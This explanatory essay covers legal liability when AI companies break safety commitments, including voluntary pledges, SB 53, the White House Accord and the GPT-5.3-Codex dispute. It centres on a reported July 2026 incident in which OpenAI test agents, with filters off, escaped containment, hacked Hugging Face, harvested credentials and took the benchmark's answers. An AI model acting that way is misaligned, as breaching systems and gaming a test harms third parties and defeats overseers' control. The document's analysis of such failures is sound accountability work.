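# Legal liability when AI companies break their safety commitments

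## Safety commitments and the kinds of legal responsibility

The companies that train the most capable AI models have made many public promises about safety, known as safety commitments. These include commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, keep risky models in secure environments while studying them, and hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. A company that breaks a commitment may be liable, meaning that the law can require it to pay money, change its conduct or accept a punishment. Liability depends heavily on the form in which the company made the promise and on whether anybody was hurt.

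These questions became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By mid-November, California and a group of nonprofits had each sued.

### The Hugging Face attack

The earliest public account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Earlier that week, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Over a weekend, the agents had harvested credentials, moved through several internal clusters of machines and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets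 on its platform. It informed law enforcement, and did not yet know whose model had been used.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and a more capable research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking so that it could see the most they could do. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software inside the test environment, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, which they then took. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found that the agents had used publicly exposed login details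 to access four accounts on four other online services.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the length of the attack at roughly two and a half days. The state puts the number of agents at about 700, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI noticed the problem itself. All agree that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and stopped it there. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team had also discovered the anomalous activity internally, but it gave no date for the discovery. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company worked out its own role only after Hugging Face had found the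 intrusion and reported it to the FBI. According to California, OpenAI itself claims to have learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, days late. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a security team can see odd traffic without understanding what it means, but a company that promises to monitor its tests has reason to prefer the account in which it noticed the problem itself.

Before the attack, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, described the company's "most robust safety stack to date" and several weeks of pressure-testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report on the model, stated that Sol had been unable in testing to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. These statements concern models that OpenAI was preparing for release, largely with safeguards on, whereas the July test ran with key safeguards off and included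 a stronger model, so the attack does not simply prove them false. OpenAI's assurances about containment are easier to challenge. California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, and OpenAI itself called the environment "highly isolated" in its July statement.

OpenAI has since conceded that, before the attack, it missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported on the company's technical review. As an outside check on that review, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how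 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public record of the earlier weeks, which matter most to whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, relies heavily on OpenAI's own account.

### Promises with and without legal force

Joint pledges are the weakest commitments in law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, told the White House that they would put their models through internal and external security testing before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a framework setting out the level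 of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Both are voluntary pledges, which no law or contract obliges the company to keep. A contract generally needs an exchange and an intention to be bound, but the companies received nothing in return for these pledges and labelled them voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies joined the original sixteen after Seoul, yet only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nobody could take the others to court for failing to publish one.

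A company's own safety framework is more detailed than a joint pledge but, on its own, no more binding. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. In the version METR quotes, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and to have appropriate security controls in place while developing one. For a model that reaches "Critical", the top level, it also promises safeguards against that risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

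All twelve, however, include a procedure for updating the framework. OpenAI once said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after a change in April 2025, the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again after the Hugging Face attack, and that the changes to its safeguards include stronger monitoring. Revisions may be justified, but anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework has to find out which version was in force at the relevant time.

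A legislature can make the same document legally binding. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer (the statute's term for the biggest companies training the most capable models) must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company still drafts its own commitments, but because of the "comply with" requirement, it is legally required to keep them.

Finally, a company may sign an agreement with a public authority. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with the company. OpenAI accepted duties in exchange for the clearance, and under the agreement an internal committee reviews the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) gives these terms second-hand, from reporting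 by Politico.

### Breaking the promise and causing the harm

Suppose a restaurant advertises that an outside inspector checks its kitchen every month, but no inspector has ever come. The restaurant has misled its customers even if nobody has fallen ill, and a public authority may be able to act against it for that alone. If a customer does get food poisoning, she can claim for her illness whether or not the restaurant advertised inspections. People often confuse these two kinds of responsibility when they talk about AI companies.

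The attack of July 2026 raises both kinds of responsibility. If OpenAI's agents had escaped without affecting anyone's systems, Hugging Face would have had no loss to claim for, but the state could still have complained that OpenAI's assurances about containment were untrue. In fact, Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists, and it could try to recover such costs even if OpenAI had fully complied with its framework. OpenAI might plausibly argue that it did comply, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it rated that model High in cybersecurity, and its duty to reduce the risk of severe harm during development, beyond security controls, starts at the Critical rating. California alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

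People who are harmed have two main routes to compensation. One is negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. If a customer slips on a floor that a shopkeeper mopped without putting up a sign, the customer has to show that a reasonable shopkeeper would have done more. In OpenAI's case, the dispute would be about whether a reasonable developer would have built a stronger test environment or watched it more closely. The missed warnings would count against the company because they help show what it could have foreseen. OpenAI may respond by pointing to the rest of the industry. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the state seems to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Courts do consider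 what others in the same trade do when they decide what is reasonable, but they can also find that the whole trade has been careless.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable no matter how careful they were. In California, a dog's owner generally has to pay when the dog bites someone in a public place, even if the owner was careful and the dog had never bitten before. If a court applied a similar rule to escaped AI agents, Hugging Face would need to prove only that the agents were OpenAI's and that they caused the damage, not that anyone at OpenAI had been careless. It is an open question whether any existing strict liability rule covers escaped AI agents.

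A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. For example, a driver has to pay a parking ticket even if the car hurt nobody. Civil penalties are well suited to broken promises because their size doesn't have to match anyone's loss. But this also means that a penalty may be small, and a small penalty may not do much to deter a rich company.

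An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to a neighbour to stop running power tools at night. In August, the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to carry out complex attacks. They are law-enforcement officers with the power to sue, but their letter was not a court order, so OpenAI would not have been in contempt of court if it had continued. The nonprofit organisations are asking a court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

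### Why the company answers and the model does not

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It acts only through human beings, so courts treat what employees do in the course of their work as the company's doing. But a company also has duties of its own, and it can breach them even if no single employee did anything very wrong.

The letter from the attorneys general gives an example of how this might happen. It quotes a Reuters report, based on four people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. If that is accurate, and each engineer handled their own evaluation competently, it would be hard to call any one engineer negligent, but the company would have chosen to run more dangerous tests than it could watch. Senate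 Bill 53 also places the duty to comply with a framework on the developer, so the developer can breach that duty without any particular employee being personally at fault.

A director or engineer who commits a wrong can be liable for it alongside the company, but the claimant has to show what that person did or failed to do, not just that they held a senior title. California has so far named only OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, plus a hundred "Does", placeholders for parties it may identify later.

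An AI model has no legal personality. It owns nothing, so it could not pay damages, and it could comply with an injunction only if the company altered it or switched it off. Legislatures created the company as a legal person and could in principle do something similar for AI systems. But Hugging Face would gain little from suing a defendant with no assets, and OpenAI might benefit if liability shifted to the model.

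The *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing of AI agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That description may well be accurate, but it is a weak answer to a negligence claim, because the complaint is about the earlier decisions of people who chose to run the test, removed the filters and relied on an environment with a security flaw. The lack of human direction would matter more under a law that requires intent. Computer-crime statutes, for instance, mostly cover people who deliberately enter systems without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

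### Who can bring which claim

Understanding the state's lawsuit requires two more terms. A deceptive practice is a statement or omission by a business that is likely to mislead people about something that matters to them. California's Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive practices, along with unlawful and unfair ones. The attorney general can sue under that law without identifying a victim, while a private claimant must have lost money or property and cannot collect civil penalties. The second term, public nuisance, means an activity that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people.

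The table lists the main claims under California law. For public nuisance and for unfair competition claims brought by the state, the remedies include those that California is seeking from OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK.

| Basis of the claim | Who can bring it | Must someone have suffered a loss? | What the claimant can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge or company framework, with no statute or agreement behind it | Nobody, on the pledge alone | Not applicable | Nothing, unless the promise was also a deceptive practice |
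| Statute that makes a safety framework binding | California's attorney general | No | Civil penalties |
| Signed agreement with a public authority | The authority that signed it | No | A court order to perform the agreement, and whatever else its terms provide |
| Unfair competition, including deceptive practices: claim by the state | California's attorney general | No | An injunction; the return of money or property to those who lost it; surrender of profits from the misconduct, if the court allows it; civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation |
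| Unfair competition, including deceptive practices: private claim | A person or organisation that has lost money or property through the practice | Yes | An injunction; the return of money or property |
| Public nuisance | Public prosecutors; a private person only if the nuisance has injured them in a special way | Not for a public claim: a serious enough danger to the community can suffice | An order to end the nuisance; damages for a specially injured person |
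| Negligence or strict liability | The injured person or company | Yes | Damages, meaning money to make good the loss |

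## Why commitments are weak when nobody is answerable for them

A voluntary pledge gives nobody a claim in court, but an AI company may still keep it because its staff believe in it or because its customers care. Most promises are also easy to keep most of the time. They become harder to keep when doing so is expensive, for instance when testers find a problem a week before a launch and a rival is about to release a similar model. Whether the company keeps its word then depends partly on what it stands to lose by breaking it.

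### The price of a broken promise

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a comparison of expected gains and losses, and the same reasoning applies to a company that is thinking of breaking a promise. Let C be the cost of keeping the promise, p the chance that somebody holds the company to account if it does not, F the penalty in that case, and R the loss the company expects from damage to its reputation. In money terms, the company gains by keeping the promise only if

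C < p × F + R

A hypothetical company has promised to give outside experts eight weeks to test every new model before release. Its latest model is behind schedule, and waiting for the tests would cost $50 million. Its lawyers put the chance of enforcement at 20%, and nobody expects customers to leave. If the penalty is $100 million, skipping the tests costs the company only $20 million on average, which is $30 million less than waiting. The penalty would have to reach $250 million for the company to break even.

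The table shows how the break-even penalty rises as enforcement becomes less likely, and how much an expected reputational loss of $30 million would lower it.

| Chance of being held to account | Break-even penalty with no reputational loss | Break-even penalty with a $30 million reputational loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $40 million |
| 20% | $250 million | $100 million |
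| 5% | $1 billion | $400 million |

Existing penalties can be much smaller than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine under California's Senate Bill 53 at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Even if enforcement were certain, the company in the example would have to commit fifty violations before the fines matched the cost of the delay.

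The formula leaves out that many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake, which gives them a reason beyond money to keep a promise. It also leaves out that the cost of keeping a promise depends on what rivals do. If two companies would each lose $50 million by delaying a model, mainly because the other would release first, both would lose much less if both delayed. A joint pledge can help, but only if each company believes the other will keep it, which is hard to believe when nobody checks.

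### When nobody inside the company owns the decision

When it is unclear who inside a company was responsible for a promise, enforcement becomes less likely long before a case gets to court, even though the law can hold the company itself liable.

Suppose a company has promised to test its models' hacking abilities only in an isolated environment. A researcher designs a test and assumes the engineers have isolated the machines. The engineers isolated them for an earlier, weaker model, and assume the security team will notice anything unusual. The security team doesn't know that the researcher has switched off the model's filters. A manager approves the schedule, but the approval form has no question about containment. When the model gets out of the test environment, each of them can blame somebody else, and each may be telling the truth. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this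 the problem of many hands.

Nobody in this company had the job of deciding whether the test was consistent with the promise, so an outside investigator may find no document showing that it wasn't. Any claim that depends on what the company knew is also harder to prove, because each employee knew only part of it. The employees have little reason to stop the test, since whoever delays a launch takes the blame for the delay, while everyone would share the blame for an escape. If this unclear responsibility cuts the chance of enforcement from 20% to 10%, the break-even penalty in the earlier example doubles to $500 million.

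Assigning the decision to someone solves only part of the problem. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, set out three conditions for accountability, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI governance. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost judges the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI-based medical devices to be strong on all three, because the agency reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. By contrast, a company that makes a voluntary pledge chooses how much outsiders see, and no body has the authority to question it about the pledge or punish it for a breach.

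OpenAI's case suggests that clear lines of authority may not be enough. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, at least some warnings reached people with the authority to act on them. Those executives may have had little reason to fear consequences for themselves, and clearer lines of authority would not have changed that.

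### What studies of AI companies have found

By July 2024 sixteen companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what each company had done. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator.

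The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It might protect its weights very well but not disclose how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

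A company could also score well without changing anything because of its promise. According to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023), experts said that the companies' practices already reflected the pledges. None of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain a model during testing, so OpenAI's top score has little bearing on the failure that let its agents reach Hugging Face.

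The study gives firmer evidence about how the White House and the companies designed the pledges. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July 2023 version also applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company whose models trailed the leaders' could claim that it had never promised anything about them.

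Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI found similar gaps in companies' own frameworks. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that an AI company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that at least one other AI company already uses. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, though Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

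Much of the wording leaves the company free to decide later. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, with 75%, described a similar position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These gaps are harder to excuse than some of the technical ones, because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, while nobody yet knows how to measure certain risks from advanced AI.

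This study examined only what companies wrote down. A company with a powerful risk officer would still score zero if its framework didn't mention one, and a company with an impressive framework might ignore it. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement.

Neither study tests whether liability makes companies keep their promises. Both measure companies when almost none of these commitments carried a penalty for breaking them, and neither compares those companies with similar ones that did face a penalty. The low scores are consistent with the incentive argument, but inexperience, secrecy or disagreement about what good safety practice requires could also explain them.

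### The White House Accord

The newest joint pledge does more than the 2023 commitments to assign responsibilities within each company. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

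Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four main commitments at length. In the first, each company promises to "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This nearly describes what went wrong in July. But the monitoring takes place "during training and deployment", and a company could argue that a test like OpenAI's was neither. The Accord also doesn't define "robust" controls or say which person or team within the company must design them.

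An internal team then has to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. This at least gives the task to an identifiable group. However, the Accord gives the team no express power to stop a training run or delay a release, so the people in charge of the launch could overrule the team even if it found a serious problem.

Each company must also find an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standards of independence and no testing methods. The company can choose and pay its own auditor, and it has no duty to publish the results, so the public may have to take the company's word that it passed.

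Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors must oversee the process, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. This is the Accord's strongest assignment of responsibility, partly because directors already owe legal duties to their company. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do if the auditor reports a serious danger and management wants to go ahead anyway.

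The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. In principle, they could use these meetings to pressure a company that falls behind, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

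No government agency supervises compliance with the Accord, and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency. Crowell & Moring describe its tasks as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, neither of which includes punishing a company that breaks the Accord.

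Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

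These dates are an improvement because they make some failures easy to spot. From 1 January a journalist can ask any of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. In terms of the formula, the dates make exposure more likely and may increase the reputational loss from a breach. The penalty for missing a deadline is still zero, unless the company falsely claims to have met it.

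### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has been policing itself for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Canada's chemical trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it a few years later.

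Members of the American association committed to codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency response. In the early years the companies assessed their own progress. The association could in theory expel a member that did badly, but had few other ways to punish one.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the federal government's public register of toxic releases. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme may not have been the cause, since the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in a 2013 study of more than 3,000 plants from 1988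 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. One plausible explanation is that companies benefited from the programme's good reputation whether or not they cleaned up.

The same two researchers found in another study that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. The programme may have done well on accidents and badly on pollution because an explosion is very expensive for the company that owns the plant, even if nobody enforces a code of practice, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from polluted air. If so, self-regulation works best against harms that the company would pay for anyway. The direct damage in the attack of July 2026 fell on Hugging Face, so for OpenAI it resembles pollution more than an explosion, unless the law makes OpenAI pay.

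The American association later made members obtain outside certification of their management systems. The Accord includes an outside auditor from the beginning, so in that respect it starts ahead of Responsible Care, but it does not even have a procedure for expelling a company.

American nuclear operators created a stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams to inspect each plant, and a plant's rating affects what its owner pays for insurance. The operators also know that if their system fails, a federal regulator can shut down a plant. Their success is therefore good evidence that companies can police each other, but weaker evidence that they would do so without a regulator.

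### Reputation, staff and speed

Defenders of voluntary pledges can accept the formula and argue that the reputational loss in it is large. Business customers may avoid a supplier they do not trust with their data. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and they can leave for a rival if their employer breaks its word. Investors may worry about lawsuits and new regulation. In the example of the delayed model, an expected reputational loss of more than $50 million would be enough to make the company keep its promise without a legal penalty.

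Some evidence supports this view. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Basu reports that Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although no court had ordered it to wait.

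But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, two months after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the attack, but private investors had evidently not abandoned the company. Customers who want to punish a company by switching also gain less when its leading competitors have similar failures. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has disclosed that its own agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Reuters reporting that Hindustan Times cites.

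Damage to a company's reputation also depends on people finding out that it broke a commitment. An outsider can see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it ran a dangerous test with too few people monitoring it. Hugging Face could detect the July attack because the agents entered its systems. If they had escaped and done nothing noticeable, the public might never have learned of it unless OpenAI chose to disclose it.

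The other main argument for voluntary pledges is speed. The White House announced commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and had eight more by September, far faster than Congress usually passes a law. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. They can also apply across countries with different legal systems. A company that faces a fine for every broken promise may choose to promise less. The field also changes every few months, and a company can quickly revise a voluntary pledge, whether to correct a mistake or to weaken a promise it finds inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

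Pledges can also prepare the way for laws. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies meant to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that the government later rescinded, while the voluntary commitments remained in place. Some states went further. California passed Senate Bill 53, and Crowell & Moring report that Illinois has required safety audits.

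The Accord could serve the same purpose, since its signatories accept in the text that turning its steps into law "over time" may make sense. If a legislature does so, the companies will find it hard to argue that audits and board oversight are impractical, because they have already promised them. But a pledge can also make a law seem less urgent. As of late October 2026, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the Accord's principles, while the White House was endorsing self-policing.

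## How to establish that a commitment was broken

Before a court or regulator can act on a broken commitment, somebody has to show that the company broke it. Companies rarely concede this. They tend to reply, sometimes correctly, that the critic has misread the commitment or that it never covered the model in question.

### Five steps

Suppose a hotel's website promises that a lifeguard will watch the pool whenever it is busy, and a guest complains that there was no lifeguard on Saturday. She can test her complaint in five steps, which work equally well for a complaint that an AI company broke its safety framework.

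1. Find the text in force on the day. The hotel may have rewritten its website on Sunday.
2. Decide what kind of statement it is. "The pool is 1.5 metres deep" states a fact, which is either true or false. "A lifeguard will watch the pool" promises conduct. "We strive to be the safest hotel in town" expresses an aim, and it is almost impossible to prove that a hotel did not strive.
3. Find the condition that triggers the promise. Here the pool has to be "busy", a word the hotel has not defined.
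4. Find out who had the authority to decide whether the condition applied. If the website leaves this to the duty manager, it isn't enough for the guest to disagree with him. She may have to show that he never looked at the pool.
5. Compare the promise with what the hotel did, using the staff rota, photographs or witnesses.

It is tempting to start with the last step, but an empty lifeguard's chair proves nothing if the promise applied only in August.

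### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of Senate Bill 53.

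The version in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. For a claim under state law, an investigator would also have to confirm which document OpenAI had designated as its framework under California's law at the time of the February release. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding text. OpenAI now designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, too late to govern that release.

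In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one entry for models with High cybersecurity capability begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The entry applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by the company's own staff. "Require" is the language of a promise, but OpenAI headed that column of the table "safeguard guidelines" and called its detailed examples of safeguards illustrative. It could therefore argue that it never promised any particular safeguard, though it would struggle to argue that it promised no safeguards at all.

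The main difficulty was establishing whether the commitment's trigger had been met. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability, but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. It relied instead on a further condition, writing that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

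The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the neighbouring column, which lists the safeguards, contains no such condition. A separate table, in its row on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. That sentence covers every High model if read alone, but it might cover only autonomous ones if read as part of its row. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity is therefore not absurd, although Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

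A model's autonomy matters on either reading, but the readings differ on who has the burden of proof. An appendix to the framework lists five kinds of argument that a company could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. If every High model needs safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its model lacks autonomy or that some other protection is good enough. If only autonomous models need them, a critic has to show that the model is autonomous.

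Neither side could easily prove whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment of the model's hacking skills, gives the company some support, since the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and planned poorly over long tasks. But OpenAI also reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

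The framework leaves the judgement to OpenAI. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the board can reverse it. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the group, had confirmed that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. Leaving the judgement to OpenAI makes a breach harder to prove, because a critic has to challenge the quality of that judgement, for instance by showing that the experts lacked the evidence they needed.

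Assessing a model under OpenAI's framework is different from changing the framework. Updates have their own procedure, which starts with a review by the Safety Advisory Group, and a note in a system card is not obviously an update. OpenAI wrote that it would make its intended meaning more explicit "in future versions", which suggests that it had not yet changed the text. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have changed the text before the release.

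The last step is to compare the commitment with what OpenAI did. OpenAI monitored how its staff used Codex, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal report the framework calls for. Based on that monitoring, it also believed that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. The table shows how the result depends on how the commitment is read.

| Reading of the framework | What a critic has to show | Likely result on the published evidence |
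|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are only guidelines | That OpenAI made a promise at all | No breach |
| OpenAI needs the safeguards only if the model has long-range autonomy | That GPT-5.3-Codex had it | Breach not proven |
| OpenAI needs the safeguards unless it can rule out long-range autonomy | That its tests could not rule it out, and that its other protections fell short | Probable breach |
| OpenAI needs the safeguards for every High model that its staff use on a large scale | That staff used it on a large scale, and that OpenAI had not shown its protections to be good enough | Probable breach, unless an unpublished report shows otherwise |

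OpenAI applied the third reading to hacking ability, where it resolved its doubts in favour of caution, but it resolved its doubts about autonomy the other way. The framework does not clearly forbid this, but it is hard to see why uncertainty should trigger safeguards for hacking but not for autonomy.

California's attorney general could have settled the question. In February his office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's later lawsuit arose from the Hugging Face attack.

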